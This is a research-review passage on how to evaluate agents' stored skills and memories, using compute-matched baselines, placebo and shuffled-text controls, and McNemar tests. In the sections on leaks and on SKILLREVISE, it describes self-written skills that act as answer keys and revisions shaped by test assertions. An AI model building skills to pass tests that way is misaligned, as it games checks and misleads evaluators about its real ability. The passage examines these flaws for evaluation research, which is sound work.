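In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) investigated what other than reuse could explain TroVE's lead. They gave PRIMITIVE the same budget as TroVE, 15 model calls per problem, followed by the same kind of vote, and averaged the results over five runs.

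| System | Model calls per problem | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRIMITIVE | 1 | 14 |
| PRIMITIVE | 15 | 24 |
| TroVE, released code | 15 | 22 |
| TroVE, corrected vote | 15 | 25 |

The last row corrects an error in TroVE's program. The original paper describes one vote among all 15 candidates, but the released code picked a winner within each mode and then chose among the three winners. After the correction TroVE led by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. (The error also complicates the IMPORT experiment. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had modified the same code, so removing a mode may have changed how the votes were pooled.)

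PRIMITIVE's original scores are very close to those of a single call. Sesterhenn and colleagues conclude that the original comparison probably set 15 attempts against PRIMITIVE's one. They list its original score as 12 per cent, which is the unweighted average across the seven subjects. Weighting each subject by its number of problems, as they do for their own results, gives 14 per cent, the same as a single call.

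TroVE's three modes gave an average of 5.5 different answers per problem, against 4.8 for PRIMITIVE. But the extra variety hardly improved its chances of finding a correct answer. At least one of the 15 programs was right on 44 per cent of problems for TroVE and 43 per cent for PRIMITIVE.

There is less evidence outside MATH. In single runs on three sets of questions about tables, PRIMITIVE with 15 calls scored 46, 25 and 15 per cent, compared with TroVE's published 47, 21 and 18. The library may have helped on the last set, HiTab, but one run isn't enough to establish that. All of these comparisons used the same small model.

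Matching LEGO-Prover's budget is harder because counting proof attempts misses the model calls that the evolver makes in the background. In their 2025 study, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore compared the total price of the tokens. Their baseline was Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which turns the English proof directly into an Isabelle proof. They gave it the same repair rules as LEGO-Prover. With gpt-4o-mini, one LEGO-Prover attempt cost 5.84 times as much as a baseline attempt. The ratio was 5.94 with gpt-4o and 14.23 with o3-mini.

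The next table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three trials. The baseline had 100 attempts per problem with gpt-4o-mini and 50 with the other models. The researchers ran the other models only on random subsets of the miniF2F test set because of the expense.

| Model and share of test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost | Attempts at equal cost |
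| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 | 17 |
| gpt-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 9 |
| gpt-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 | 8 |
| gpt-4o, 5% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 6 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 | 4 |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 3 |

With gpt-4o on 20 per cent of the test set, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent of problems and the baseline solved 23.1 per cent. The subset has 49 problems, so over three trials these rates correspond to 43 and 34 solved out of 147. But LEGO-Prover's 50 attempts cost about as much as 50 × 5.94 ≈ 297 baseline attempts. For the cost of the baseline's 50 attempts, LEGO-Prover gets only 9 attempts and solves 35, one more than the baseline over all three trials.

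In the gpt-4o-mini row, the only one with the full test set, LEGO-Prover trailed by 10 points with equal attempts and almost six times the spending, so a lack of computation can't explain the deficit. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected the wording of the prompts, but paraphrasing them made no clear difference on a small sample of problems. The 2023 results could still be correct for the older models they came from, but LEGO-Prover's advantage did not carry over to gpt-4o-mini.

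Cutting LEGO-Prover to a few attempts might also stop it before its library becomes useful, so the researchers extended the baseline's runs towards LEGO-Prover's full budget as well. The baseline stayed ahead of LEGO-Prover or within one standard deviation of it throughout. With o3-mini, which cost more than twice what they had expected, they could not afford to extend the baseline to a comparable budget.

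Both ways of matching use a proxy for computation. Sesterhenn and colleagues matched the number of model calls, but TroVE still took 148 hours on MATH while PRIMITIVE took 84. Token prices leave out the processor time Isabelle needs to check proofs, and what a company charges may not track how much computation its hardware does.

An equal-compute comparison on one benchmark can undervalue a library that will be used afterwards. If growing the library takes *G* compute and saves *s* on each later problem, the library breaks even after *G*/*s* problems. A single stored program can break even quickly when every task is the same kind of puzzle. LEGO-Prover and TroVE reused so little that *s* was close to zero, so a longer series of similar problems would not have helped.

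### Benchmarks with little to reuse

The libraries may have gone unused because the problems had little in common. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too diverse, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what they share. A stored function that checks for primes adds little when a model can import one. The *LEGO-Prover* paper also mentions that many miniF2F problems are easy enough to solve without any lemma.

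If so, the audits show that the gains on these benchmarks did not come from reuse, but not whether the systems could build a useful library for other tasks. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) propose a synthetic benchmark whose tasks come from a known library. A tester would then know in advance which functions are worth storing and could check whether a system finds and reuses them.

### Shared skills in an image editor

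A more recent system shows much more reuse across tasks. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026), an agent operated desktop programs by mouse and keyboard. In the image editor GIMP, it worked through the same 26 tasks 35 times. Between passes, another model wrote and revised skills based on what had happened. The agent saw only each skill's name and description and had to request the full text, which left a record. The system also recorded which task each skill came from.

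The final GIMP library held 27 skills, and the agent requested at least one in 82.4 per cent of its runs. It fetched a skill from a different task in 43.3 per cent of recorded requests.

That is far more sharing than in the LEGO-Prover logs, but the two counts measure different stages. A requested skill reached the agent's prompt, just as the 1,233 lemmas reached the prover. Hu and colleagues warn that a request does not establish causal transfer, because the record doesn't show whether the agent followed the skill or benefited from it.

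The share of requests that crossed from one task to another is also lower than chance would produce. If the skills had come evenly from all 26 tasks and the agent had picked them at random, about 96 per cent of requests would have been for a skill from another task. The agent strongly favoured skills from the task it was working on, which it had already attempted in every earlier pass. Much of the library's use therefore looks like retrying a task with notes from earlier attempts. On one task, making a background transparent, the agent succeeded in only 2 of 35 attempts, even though the system repeatedly revised a skill that the task had produced.

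Hu and colleagues compared the scores with a second run whose library stayed empty. In GIMP, the agent that later received skills was 4.0 points behind during the first five passes, when both libraries were empty. After those passes, it averaged 80.2 per cent and the agent without skills 74.4. But there was only one run per condition, and runs could differ a lot by chance. In the word processor Writer, the agent that later received skills was 9.1 points ahead before it had any and 11.8 points ahead afterwards.

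An empty library removes every skill, so this control can't separate the effect of skills reused across tasks from the effect of those that weren't. Per-problem isolation could do this by giving each GIMP task access only to the skills it had produced itself. Any drop in the score would then measure how much skills from other tasks had helped.

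## SkillsBench: instructions a model writes for itself

The skills in the GIMP experiment came from repeated attempts at the same tasks. A model can also write a skill before attempting a task, using only what it already knows. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skills help. In the March 2026 version of the paper, self-written skills lowered success by about 1 percentage point on average, while curated skills, which people had selected and checked, raised it by about 16. Li and colleagues concluded that models can't reliably write the procedures that they benefit from reading. But no agent in the experiment received a skill from an earlier run, so the result is weak evidence about how well self-written skills work when reused.

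### Three conditions on the same tasks

Each SkillsBench task has a written instruction, a container with the data, a reference solution and a test script that checks whether the agent succeeded. In one task, the agent must use streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. In another, it must create a pivot table in a spreadsheet. The March version has 84 scored tasks from 11 fields. Li and colleagues ran seven combinations of harness and model: four Claude models in Claude Code, two Gemini models in Google's Gemini CLI, and GPT-5.2 in Codex. They compared three conditions.

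- No skill: the agent gets only the instruction.
- Curated skills: the container also holds one or more skills for this kind of task. The instruction doesn't mention them, so the agent has to find and apply them itself.
- Self-generated skills: the skills folder starts empty, and an extra prompt tells the agent to write its own skills first.

Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3 to 40.6 per cent. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and 16 of the 84 tasks had lower scores with the skills. A later version of the paper, with 87 tasks, 18 combinations and newer models, reports almost the same average gain of 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent.

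The results for self-generated skills changed much more between the versions. The table gives pass rates in per cent for the combinations that Li and colleagues tested under all three conditions.

| Version | Harness and model | No skill | Self-generated | Curated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| March | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 45.3 |
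| March | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| March | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
| March | Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| Later | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Later | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Later | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The five March combinations lost 1.3 points on average with self-generated skills. Most of that comes from GPT-5.2, which lost 5.6 points, while the four Claude models lost only about 0.3 points on average. (The March paper prints average pass rates of 24.3 per cent without skills and 21.0 per cent with self-generated ones, which looks like a loss of 3.3 points. The first average includes the two Gemini models and the second doesn't.)

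The curated skills are a high bar for comparison. Li and colleagues took them from the top quarter of skills by quality rating, and they average 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. Reviewers also rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance. The 16-point gain therefore estimates what good skills add on tasks where skills matter, and an ordinary skill on an ordinary task would probably add less. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no placebo control, so some of the gain could come from the longer prompt.

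People may not have written all of these skills. The benchmark requires humans to write the task instructions and screens those instructions for machine-written text. Its rules for skills require them to be correct, consistent and general, and a skill that a model drafted and a person corrected could meet those requirements.

### Writing and solving in one session

For the self-generated condition in the March version, Li and colleagues appended a prompt to the instruction and left the rest of the task as it was. The prompt told the agent to:

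1. work out what knowledge, programming interfaces or techniques the task needs,
2. write one to five skill documents, each about one tool or technique and reusable for similar tasks,
3. save them in the skills folder,
4. solve the task with the documents as reference.

The agent therefore wrote its instructions and solved the task in the same session. When the run ended, the benchmark deleted the container and everything the agent had written. There was no carry-over run, so these files never became self-written artefacts.

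A reusable skill carries information from one run to a later run that lacks it. Suppose an agent spends an hour on a payroll file before discovering that the file stores dates as the number of days since 1900. A note saying so could save the next agent an hour. In the March experiment, no later agent used the notes, and each agent had to write its own before doing the work that would have taught it details like the date format.

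The agent wrote the documents itself just before it began to solve the task, so they contained nothing new to it. At most, they could have served as a reminder on long tasks, because the set-up dropped the oldest part of the conversation once the conversation exceeded 8,000 tokens. The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling an agent to plan in writing before it starts.

Such planning uses up steps that the agent could have used to solve the task. The set-up allowed 10, 30 or 50 steps, depending on the task's difficulty. With a limit of 10, an agent without skills could use every step on the solution, but an agent that uses 3 to write documents has only 7 left, so even accurate documents could lower its score. Two smaller differences were that agents in the self-generated condition made three runs per task instead of five, and that Li and colleagues repeated some of those runs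 after technical errors, which they did not do in the other conditions.

Li and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the documents were often vague. One contained advice to use pandas, a Python library for data tables, but no explanation of how. On manufacturing and finance tasks, the models often failed to identify the need for specialist knowledge. This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that asking these models to write down relevant knowledge before they started did not improve their work.

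### A writer and a separate solver

In the later version, Li and colleagues had a *creator* look at the task and write skills, with instructions not to solve it, and then had a *solver* attempt it. With Codex and Gemini CLI, they placed the skills in the solver's environment in advance. With Claude Code, the creator and solver ran one after the other in a single trial. Separating the roles comes closer to testing reuse, although the creator still had no attempt to learn from.

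Self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 points with Claude Code, 11.3 with Codex and 11.5 with Gemini CLI. The pass rate fell with Claude Code even though the runs with self-generated skills used a higher reasoning setting than the runs without skills.

To find out why, Li and colleagues audited individual runs. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never listed, read or mentioned the self-generated skills. By comparison, agents opened the curated skills in 99 per cent of runs with GPT-5.5 in Codex and 90 per cent with Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the harnesses, whose built-in discovery mechanism points agents to curated skills. The comparison between curated and self-generated skills therefore reflects both the quality of the text and how likely an agent is to read it.

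A skill file's content can't lower a score if the agent never opens the file. If the audited runs are typical, something else must explain most of the drop of more than 11 points with these two harnesses. But the runs may well be atypical, since Li and colleagues chose them for extreme differences between conditions. Running the same two-stage procedure with an empty skills folder would show how much of the drop comes from the procedure.

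In the Claude Code runs, writing a skill could interfere with solving the task. One task was to convert a 3D model to a different file format. The skill creator produced a correct conversion but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while it was still writing the skill, and the agent failed a task that it passed both without skills and with curated ones.

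Other solvers trusted a skill that was wrong. On a task about the mass of a scanned object, the self-generated skill stated firmly that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Two solvers ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task warns against the millimetre assumption. Ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the test script to also accept answers based on millimetres, which makes this example weaker evidence of a bad skill.

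### Skills written after an attempt

SkillsBench leaves open whether models write better skills after attempting a task. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written before and after an attempt, using 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench. Each task had several variants with different data, numbers or wording, for a total of 100. A model received the instruction and one example and wrote its skills once. A separate solver, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used those skills on every variant of the task, so a skill that contained only the answer to one variant would not help with the others.

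They tested four ways of writing a skill:

- One-shot: the model writes the skill in a single pass, as in SkillsBench.
- Self-feedback: it writes a skill, attempts the task with it, reviews its own attempt and revises the skill.
- Teacher feedback: after a failed attempt it may question a second model, which can see the human-written skill but must not reveal it. It then revises its own skill.
- Skill Creator: it follows a fixed procedure from Anthropic for analysing the task, looking for special cases, writing the skill and checking it.

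The table shows results when Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the solver, wrote the skills. The third column gives the gain over using no skill as a share of the gain from human-written skills. For one-shot writing, this is (30.3 − 10.2) / (74.5 − 10.2), or 31 per cent.

| Skills | Accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed (%) | Skills that the solver used (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.2 | 0 | – |
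| One-shot | 30.3 | 31 | 58 |
| Self-feedback | 26.5 | 25 | 51 |
| Teacher feedback | 34.0 | 37 | 49 |
| Skill Creator | 16.7 | 10 | 83 |
| Human-written | 74.5 | 100 | 88 |

Zhong and colleagues repeated this with five other models as writers. The best result closed about 45 per cent of the gap, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 39 per cent.

One-shot skills helped considerably here, although the model wrote them without attempting the task. Lack of experience therefore can't fully explain why self-generated skills failed in SkillsBench. Zhong and colleagues gave the skills to a different, stronger model, which used more than half of them. They also kept only tasks on which an agent without skills succeeded at most half the time, so skills had more room to help. The solver used most of Skill Creator's skills but gained little from them, so using a skill was not enough to benefit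 from it.

Self-feedback, in which the model attempts the task and then reviews its own work, scored 3.8 points below one-shot writing in the table. A single task is worth 5 points, so this difference doesn't establish that self-feedback does harm. But when Zhong and colleagues varied the number of rounds, skills kept improving with outside feedback and drifted with repeated self-feedback. Skills written with teacher feedback are not purely self-written, because the teacher has read the human-written skill and some of that knowledge can reach the model through the teacher's answers.

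Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillEvolBench* that the agents in SkillsBench write their skills before they have attempted the task or seen a test result. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in 30 families, each family built around one procedure. An agent first works through three learning tasks in each family. After an attempt, a separate model call receives a summary of what the agent did and the test results, then decides whether to write a skill, revise one or leave the skill library unchanged. Lei and colleagues then freeze the library and test it on three harder tasks per family. One embeds the procedure in a broader request, another includes a tempting shortcut, and the third requires several skills at once.

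As one control, Lei and colleagues give some agents the records of earlier attempts instead of the skills distilled from them, which shows whether the distillation adds anything. As another, they rerun the learning tasks with the finished library to compare its effect on those tasks with its effect on new ones.

In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with a deliberately incomplete skill for each family, which a model had drafted and the researchers had edited, and the system revised the skills after failures. Success on the learning tasks was 37.8 per cent without skills and 51.1 per cent when they were rerun with the finished library. On the harder tasks it was 38.9 per cent in both cases. A tester who had rerun only the learning tasks would have reported a gain of 13 points and missed that none of it carried over to the harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the harder tasks fell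 from 35.6 per cent without skills to 28.9 per cent with them.

Across ten model configurations, self-written skills helped only sometimes on the harder tasks. The raw records often worked better, which suggests that the models left out useful details when they condensed their experience into skills.

SkillLearnBench (Zhong and colleagues) found that every method improved on using no skill, while SkillEvolBench (Lei and colleagues) found no dependable gain. The difficulty of the tests probably explains much of the difference, since the variants in SkillLearnBench keep the structure of the original task and the later tasks in SkillEvolBench change it. In both studies, more effort didn't guarantee a better skill. Stronger models did not consistently write better skills in SkillLearnBench, and more frequent updates in SkillEvolBench could fill the library with details of particular episodes.

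### Keeping the answer out of a skill

All of these comparisons depend on what a skill is allowed to contain. For the flood task, a skill may recommend the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard method of the US Geological Survey, and explain how to fit it. It may not list the stations that will flood. SkillsBench's rules for curated skills forbid:

- file names, paths and identifiers from the task,
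- constants and other values from its specification,
- exact sequences of commands that solve it,
- references to particular tests or expected outputs.

A skill must also apply to a class of tasks, and its author must write it independently of the benchmark's specifications. An agent built on Claude Code checks every submission for leaks, and the maintainers reject tasks that fail. Human reviewers then assess the skill and look for shortcuts in the task. For the later version, this process reduced 400 candidate tasks to 87.

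A search of this kind can find a copied path or number, but it may miss some leaks, so it can't establish that a skill has none. A tester would have to plant known leaks to estimate how many the search misses. The text of a skill also doesn't show whether its author had seen the tests.

Some skills give help that is more specific than a general method but less than a full answer. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks on which curated skills helped most, with an average gain of 67 points. Some of those skills specified the exact file format that the test script inspects, or the property of the result that it checks. An expert writing for colleagues might include the same details, since real work also has required formats. But each task has only one version, so nobody can tell how much of the gain would remain if the format changed.

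Self-generated skills can also leak answers. On a task about a web page whose elements shift while it loads, Claude Code always succeeded with its own skill and never with the curated one. The agent that wrote the skill had worked in the same environment that the test script would later check. The skill listed the faulty components, every label that the tests checked for and the order in which to make the repairs. Li and colleagues call this skill an answer key, and the task was the clearest success for self-generated skills in their audit.

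The risk grows when a model revises a skill after seeing test results. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent with a skill, collects the failed checks, edits the skill and tries the same task again, for up to three rounds. It stops after the first success and keeps the best version. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 solved 36.05 per cent of tasks without a skill, 39.53 per cent with a one-shot skill and 61.63 per cent with revised skills. These percentages match 31, 34 and 53 of 86 tasks, so the one-shot skill solved only three more tasks than no skill, a difference that could easily be chance.

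The larger gain combines better skills with more attempts. Suppose an agent solves 34 tasks with the first skill and fails the other 52, and that revising the skill has no effect. If each new attempt at a failed task still has a 14 per cent chance of success, three more attempts would solve about 1 − 0.86³ = 36 per cent of them, or 19 tasks, bringing the total to the reported 53. The real chance of success on a retry may be much lower, but ruling out retries as the explanation would require a baseline with four attempts and no revision.

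In each round, the system also gives the revising model a description of what the tests require, including output paths, formats and the assertions that decide between pass and fail. SkillsBench's rules bar much of this material from curated skills. The system can carry general repair advice from one task to another, and the researchers filter that advice to remove task-specific constants, output paths, hidden answers and shortcuts aimed at the tests. They also restrict what the skills themselves may retain. These rules have the same limit as SkillsBench's audit, because a revised skill can reflect what the tests reward without copying a line from them.

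The researchers report that the revised skills also helped other models, and take this as a sign of reusable knowledge. But an answer key would help other models just as well on the same task. A better test is to freeze the revised skill and try it on new variants of the task with different data, paths and expected values, as Zhong and colleagues did with theirs. If the output format also changes, a skill that only encodes what the old tests checked should lose its advantage.

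## SkillCenter and LAGO: irrelevant and shuffled text as controls

SkillsBench had no placebo control, which matters because adding a skill changes several things at once. The prompt gets longer and gains headings and numbered steps, and a model that reads a procedure may plan when it would otherwise have answered directly. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, points out that the names and descriptions of skills can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent never opens a skill.

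In *EconSkills* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, agents given a matching skill succeeded in 49.3 per cent of runs, and agents given the raw record of one matching run succeeded in 7.0 per cent. *EconSkills* doesn't attribute the whole difference to the skill's more abstract wording, because the two prompts also differed in length and presentation.

A placebo text of the same length and form avoids much of this problem. It can be irrelevant to every task in the test, or real stored material that belongs to a different task.

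### Four arms on the same tasks

Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, describe a library of 216,938 skills and test it with four models. Each model attempted the same tasks under different conditions, or arms:

- No skill: the model sees only the task.
- Keyword: the prompt also contains the three skills whose titles best match the task, which is how a user of the library would get them.
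- Placebo: the prompt contains three irrelevant skills of matched length, the same three for every task.
- Oracle: the prompt contains the one skill with the information that the task requires. Sha and colleagues used this arm only on tasks they had built for it.

The main set had about 2,000 tasks from 51 fields, such as database queries, parsing and graph algorithms. A script checked each answer against a hidden reference. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 2,028 tasks, and the other models attempted a shared sample of 503. The models answered in a single pass, without an agent's usual tools and steps. Sha and colleagues then dropped every field in which a model had solved nothing without skills.

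In the table, "net tasks" is the number of tasks the model solved only with the added text, minus the number it solved only without it.

| Model | Tasks kept | No skill (%) | Keyword (%) | Placebo (%) | Keyword, net tasks | Placebo, net tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96 | 96 | 96 | +1 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87 | 83 | 84 | −77 | −57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93 | 91 | 91 | −9 | −7 |
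| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93 | 92 | 93 | −4 | 0 |

Dropping fields could hide gains, since a model that had solved nothing in a field could only improve there. This removed 49 tasks for Haiku, but even if keyword skills had solved all 49, Haiku would still have finished 28 tasks behind. Gemini also had 49 tasks removed, out of only 503, so a real gain could be missing from its row.

### The McNemar test

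Sha and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which suits two conditions tried on the same tasks. Tasks that the model solved in both arms, or in neither, carry no information about which arm is better, so the test sets them aside. Let *b* be the number of tasks solved only with the skill and *c* the number solved only without it. If the skill makes no difference, each of these *n* = *b* + *c* tasks is equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

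p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ.

Here *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of *n*, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

In *EconSkills*, a matching skill turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures (p = 0.0031). But the 300 pairs of runs came from only 100 tasks, and runs on the same task are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

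Outcomes also change by chance, so Zhang warns against reading these counts as 46 cases where the skill helped and 21 where it did harm. If a model solves certain tasks half the time regardless of what is in the prompt, about a quarter of them will change from failure to success between two runs, and about a quarter from success to failure.

The test also needs both counts, not just their difference. Sha and colleagues call the keyword and placebo arms statistically indistinguishable, but the p-values in their table compare the keyword arm with no skill. The net counts imply that Haiku solved 20 fewer tasks with keyword skills than with the placebo. If it solved 30 tasks only with keyword skills and 50 only with the placebo, p would be about 0.03. If those counts were 60 and 80, p would be about 0.11.

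### Why the keyword skills did not help

Keyword skills did no better than irrelevant ones with any of the four models. Sha and colleagues conclude that the extra text caused the losses and that the content added nothing, because the models already knew how to do these tasks. Pass rates were 87 to 96 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

Poor retrieval could produce the same pattern. In another experiment, Sha and colleagues wrote 18 tasks that asked for specific values from research papers, such as doses and sample sizes. The library had a skill containing each answer, but the search by title returned unrelated skills, including a guide to monitoring software. If the search did as badly on the main tasks, the keyword arm also supplied irrelevant text and was in effect a second placebo.

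None of the four models solved any of the 18 tasks without a skill, with the placebo or with keyword skills. With the right skill, they solved between 61 and 78 per cent. Gemini, for example, solved 12 tasks only with the skill and none only without it, so p = 2 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0005. On another set of tasks, which depended on invented rules such as a custom checksum, the models solved between 72 and 100 per cent with the skill that stated the rule and none in the other three arms.

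Extra text can't explain the increase from zero to 61 per cent, because the placebo stayed at zero. But the skills for the 18 research tasks contained the answers, so the model only had to find and copy them. A placebo shows that the content mattered, but held-out tasks are needed to tell whether that content was a general method or a stored answer.

A language-model pipeline wrote 114,565 of the library's skills from papers, code repositories and web pages. The rest came from public GitHub repositories and ClawHub, a marketplace for skills. None came from the tested models' own earlier attempts. A tester can apply the same control to a self-written playbook by replacing it with unrelated notes of the same length. The size of the effect may differ for self-written notes, because an agent that writes them after failing at similar tasks may record what the model lacks, or answers.

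### When a placebo is not neutral

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) comes closer to the self-written case. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data work, and nobody edited them. The placebo was a set of instructions for organising office supplies, with similar sections and a token count within 1 per cent of the real skill's. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3 per cent without a skill, 67.5 with the real skill and 66.9 with the placebo. The real skill scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the placebo, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.2 to 3.4.

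Huang did not test an expert-written skill, and acknowledges that the study can't show whether a good skill's benefit would have shown up on these tasks. SkillCenter's oracle arm provides that kind of check. Huang also calls the office-supply text a control, "not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, found signs of exactly that. They tested 31 public web-development skills on 117 suitable pairings of skill and project. For the placebo, they replaced each skill with one for an unrelated kind of project, matched in length to within 5 per cent. This splits the total effect in two:

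real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo).

The table gives the average change in percentage points, where a model had two attempts at each task.

| Model | Real skill − no skill | Placebo − no skill | Real skill − placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

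Qwen did best with no skill. The irrelevant text lowered its score by 3.5 points, so a tester who compared the real skill only with this placebo would report a gain of 1.2 points. With GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the placebo had little effect, and most of the loss appeared only with the real skill.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, guards against this error by requiring an artefact to beat first a baseline without it, and then a placebo of the same form. İşcan applied this rule to small models that retried programming tasks after a failure. The models had four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks. They passed the public tests on 10 tasks when the prompt described the error pattern, and on 12 when the prompt had the same structure without the relevant content. The error description therefore did not beat the placebo. İşcan adds that this does not prove the two prompts equivalent, which would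 require a separate test.

### LAGO: the right procedure on the wrong task

In *LAGO*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) shuffled material that an agent had written. In their system, a coordinating agent splits a task into parts and gives each part to a specialised sub-agent from a library. If none is suitable, the coordinator writes one, specifying its role, goal, permitted tools and limits. The new sub-agent is added to the library if it passes its checks and differs enough from the others. The main experiments used a frozen Qwen model for both the coordinator and the sub-agents.

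Wu and colleagues seeded the library from tasks outside the evaluation, so that it would not contain earlier work on the test tasks. If some of those outside tasks came from the same software projects as the test tasks, the seed may still contain knowledge about those projects. In one run over 150 tasks, the library began with 123 sub-agents, shrank to about 80 when the system merged near-duplicates, and ended with 86. The system reused a stored sub-agent 276 times and wrote a new one 51 times.

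To find out whether this reuse helped, Wu and colleagues ran an ablation on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The full system solved 30. It solved 28 when they shuffled the content of the reused sub-agents, and 24 when they disabled the library. If these differences reflected real effects, the library's contribution would split as follows:

30 − 24 = (30 − 28) + (28 − 24) = 2 + 4.

Only two of the six tasks would depend on matching content to the task. The other four would depend on features that survive shuffling, such as the standard layout of a sub-agent's instructions or general advice that suits most software repairs.

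Fifty tasks are too few to establish this. Wu and colleagues published only the totals for these configurations, so nobody can run a McNemar test on them. The totals do set a lower limit on each p-value, which assumes that every task result that changed did so in the same direction.

| Comparison | Difference in tasks solved | Smallest possible p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system and shuffled content | 2 | 0.50 |
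| Shuffled content and no library | 4 | 0.13 |
| Full system and no library | 6 | 0.03 |

The effect of shuffling can't be statistically significant, however the individual tasks turned out. The effect of disabling the library is significant at the 5 per cent level only if no task went the other way. With one reversal (seven tasks against one), p is 0.07. Reversals are common in such comparisons. Wu and colleagues did publish the paired outcomes of another experiment, which compared two versions of the coordinator on 50 tasks, and the net gain of three tasks came from five gains and two losses.

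Suppose outcomes differed on 14 per cent of tasks, as in that experiment, and shuffling really lowered the score by 4 percentage points. A tester would then need roughly 700 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent level, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Several runs per task would help, and reruns with harmless changes to the prompt would show how much the score moves when nothing relevant has changed.

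Wu and colleagues caution that reuse is "measured, but not fully isolated", and that the shuffled content did not match every property of the original. They also counted unfinished runs as failures, so a couple of technical problems in one configuration could account for a difference of two tasks.

### What each control holds fixed

Irrelevant and shuffled text answer different questions because they leave different things unchanged.

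| | Irrelevant text | Shuffled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the real artefact | Length, position in the prompt, general format | Usually also the author, style and broad subject |
| Different | The subject | Which task the text belongs to |
| The real artefact looks too good if | The text distracts the model | The text gives plausible but wrong instructions |
| The real artefact looks too weak if | The text contains advice that helps with anything | The text comes from a very similar task |

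A tester has to build in some of these similarities. For instance, shuffled entries can differ in length unless the tester pairs entries of similar size. Sha and colleagues used the same irrelevant text throughout, so an unusually distracting passage would affect every comparison. Using several different placebos would reduce that risk.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled shuffle in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. Their agent kept notes in files during a long task, and at certain points the system cleared its conversation, so it had to continue from the notes. The first time this happened, the researchers made three copies of the situation. One copy kept its notes, another had blank files, and the third received notes of matched length from a different task of the same type. Blank files lowered success by 14.1 points on average across four types of task, and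 the wrong notes lowered it by 11.5.

Most of the benefit of those notes therefore depended on their matching the task, whereas in LAGO two-thirds of the apparent benefit remained after shuffling. The notes recorded the state of one unfinished task and were never passed to a later one, so they were of little use on other tasks. LAGO stores procedures that are meant to work on many tasks.

A shuffle can also leave the content in place. *RaMem* (2026) describes a memory system that labels each entry with its session and time. Shuffling the time labels among the entries reduced the share of relevant memories in the first ten results from 76 to 67 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini. On questions that depended on time, the share fell from 81 to 24 per cent. This tests whether the labels help the system find the right memory, but it doesn't measure how useful the memories are.

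For a library of reusable procedures, a small loss from shuffling could mean either that the stored content is useless or that it is so general that any entry helps with any task. An irrelevant placebo can separate these possibilities, because general advice on repairing software should beat equally long advice on office supplies only if it is useful. Randomly including or omitting individual lessons could then show which ones contribute.

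## Dynamic Cheatsheet: one stored program and the Game of 24

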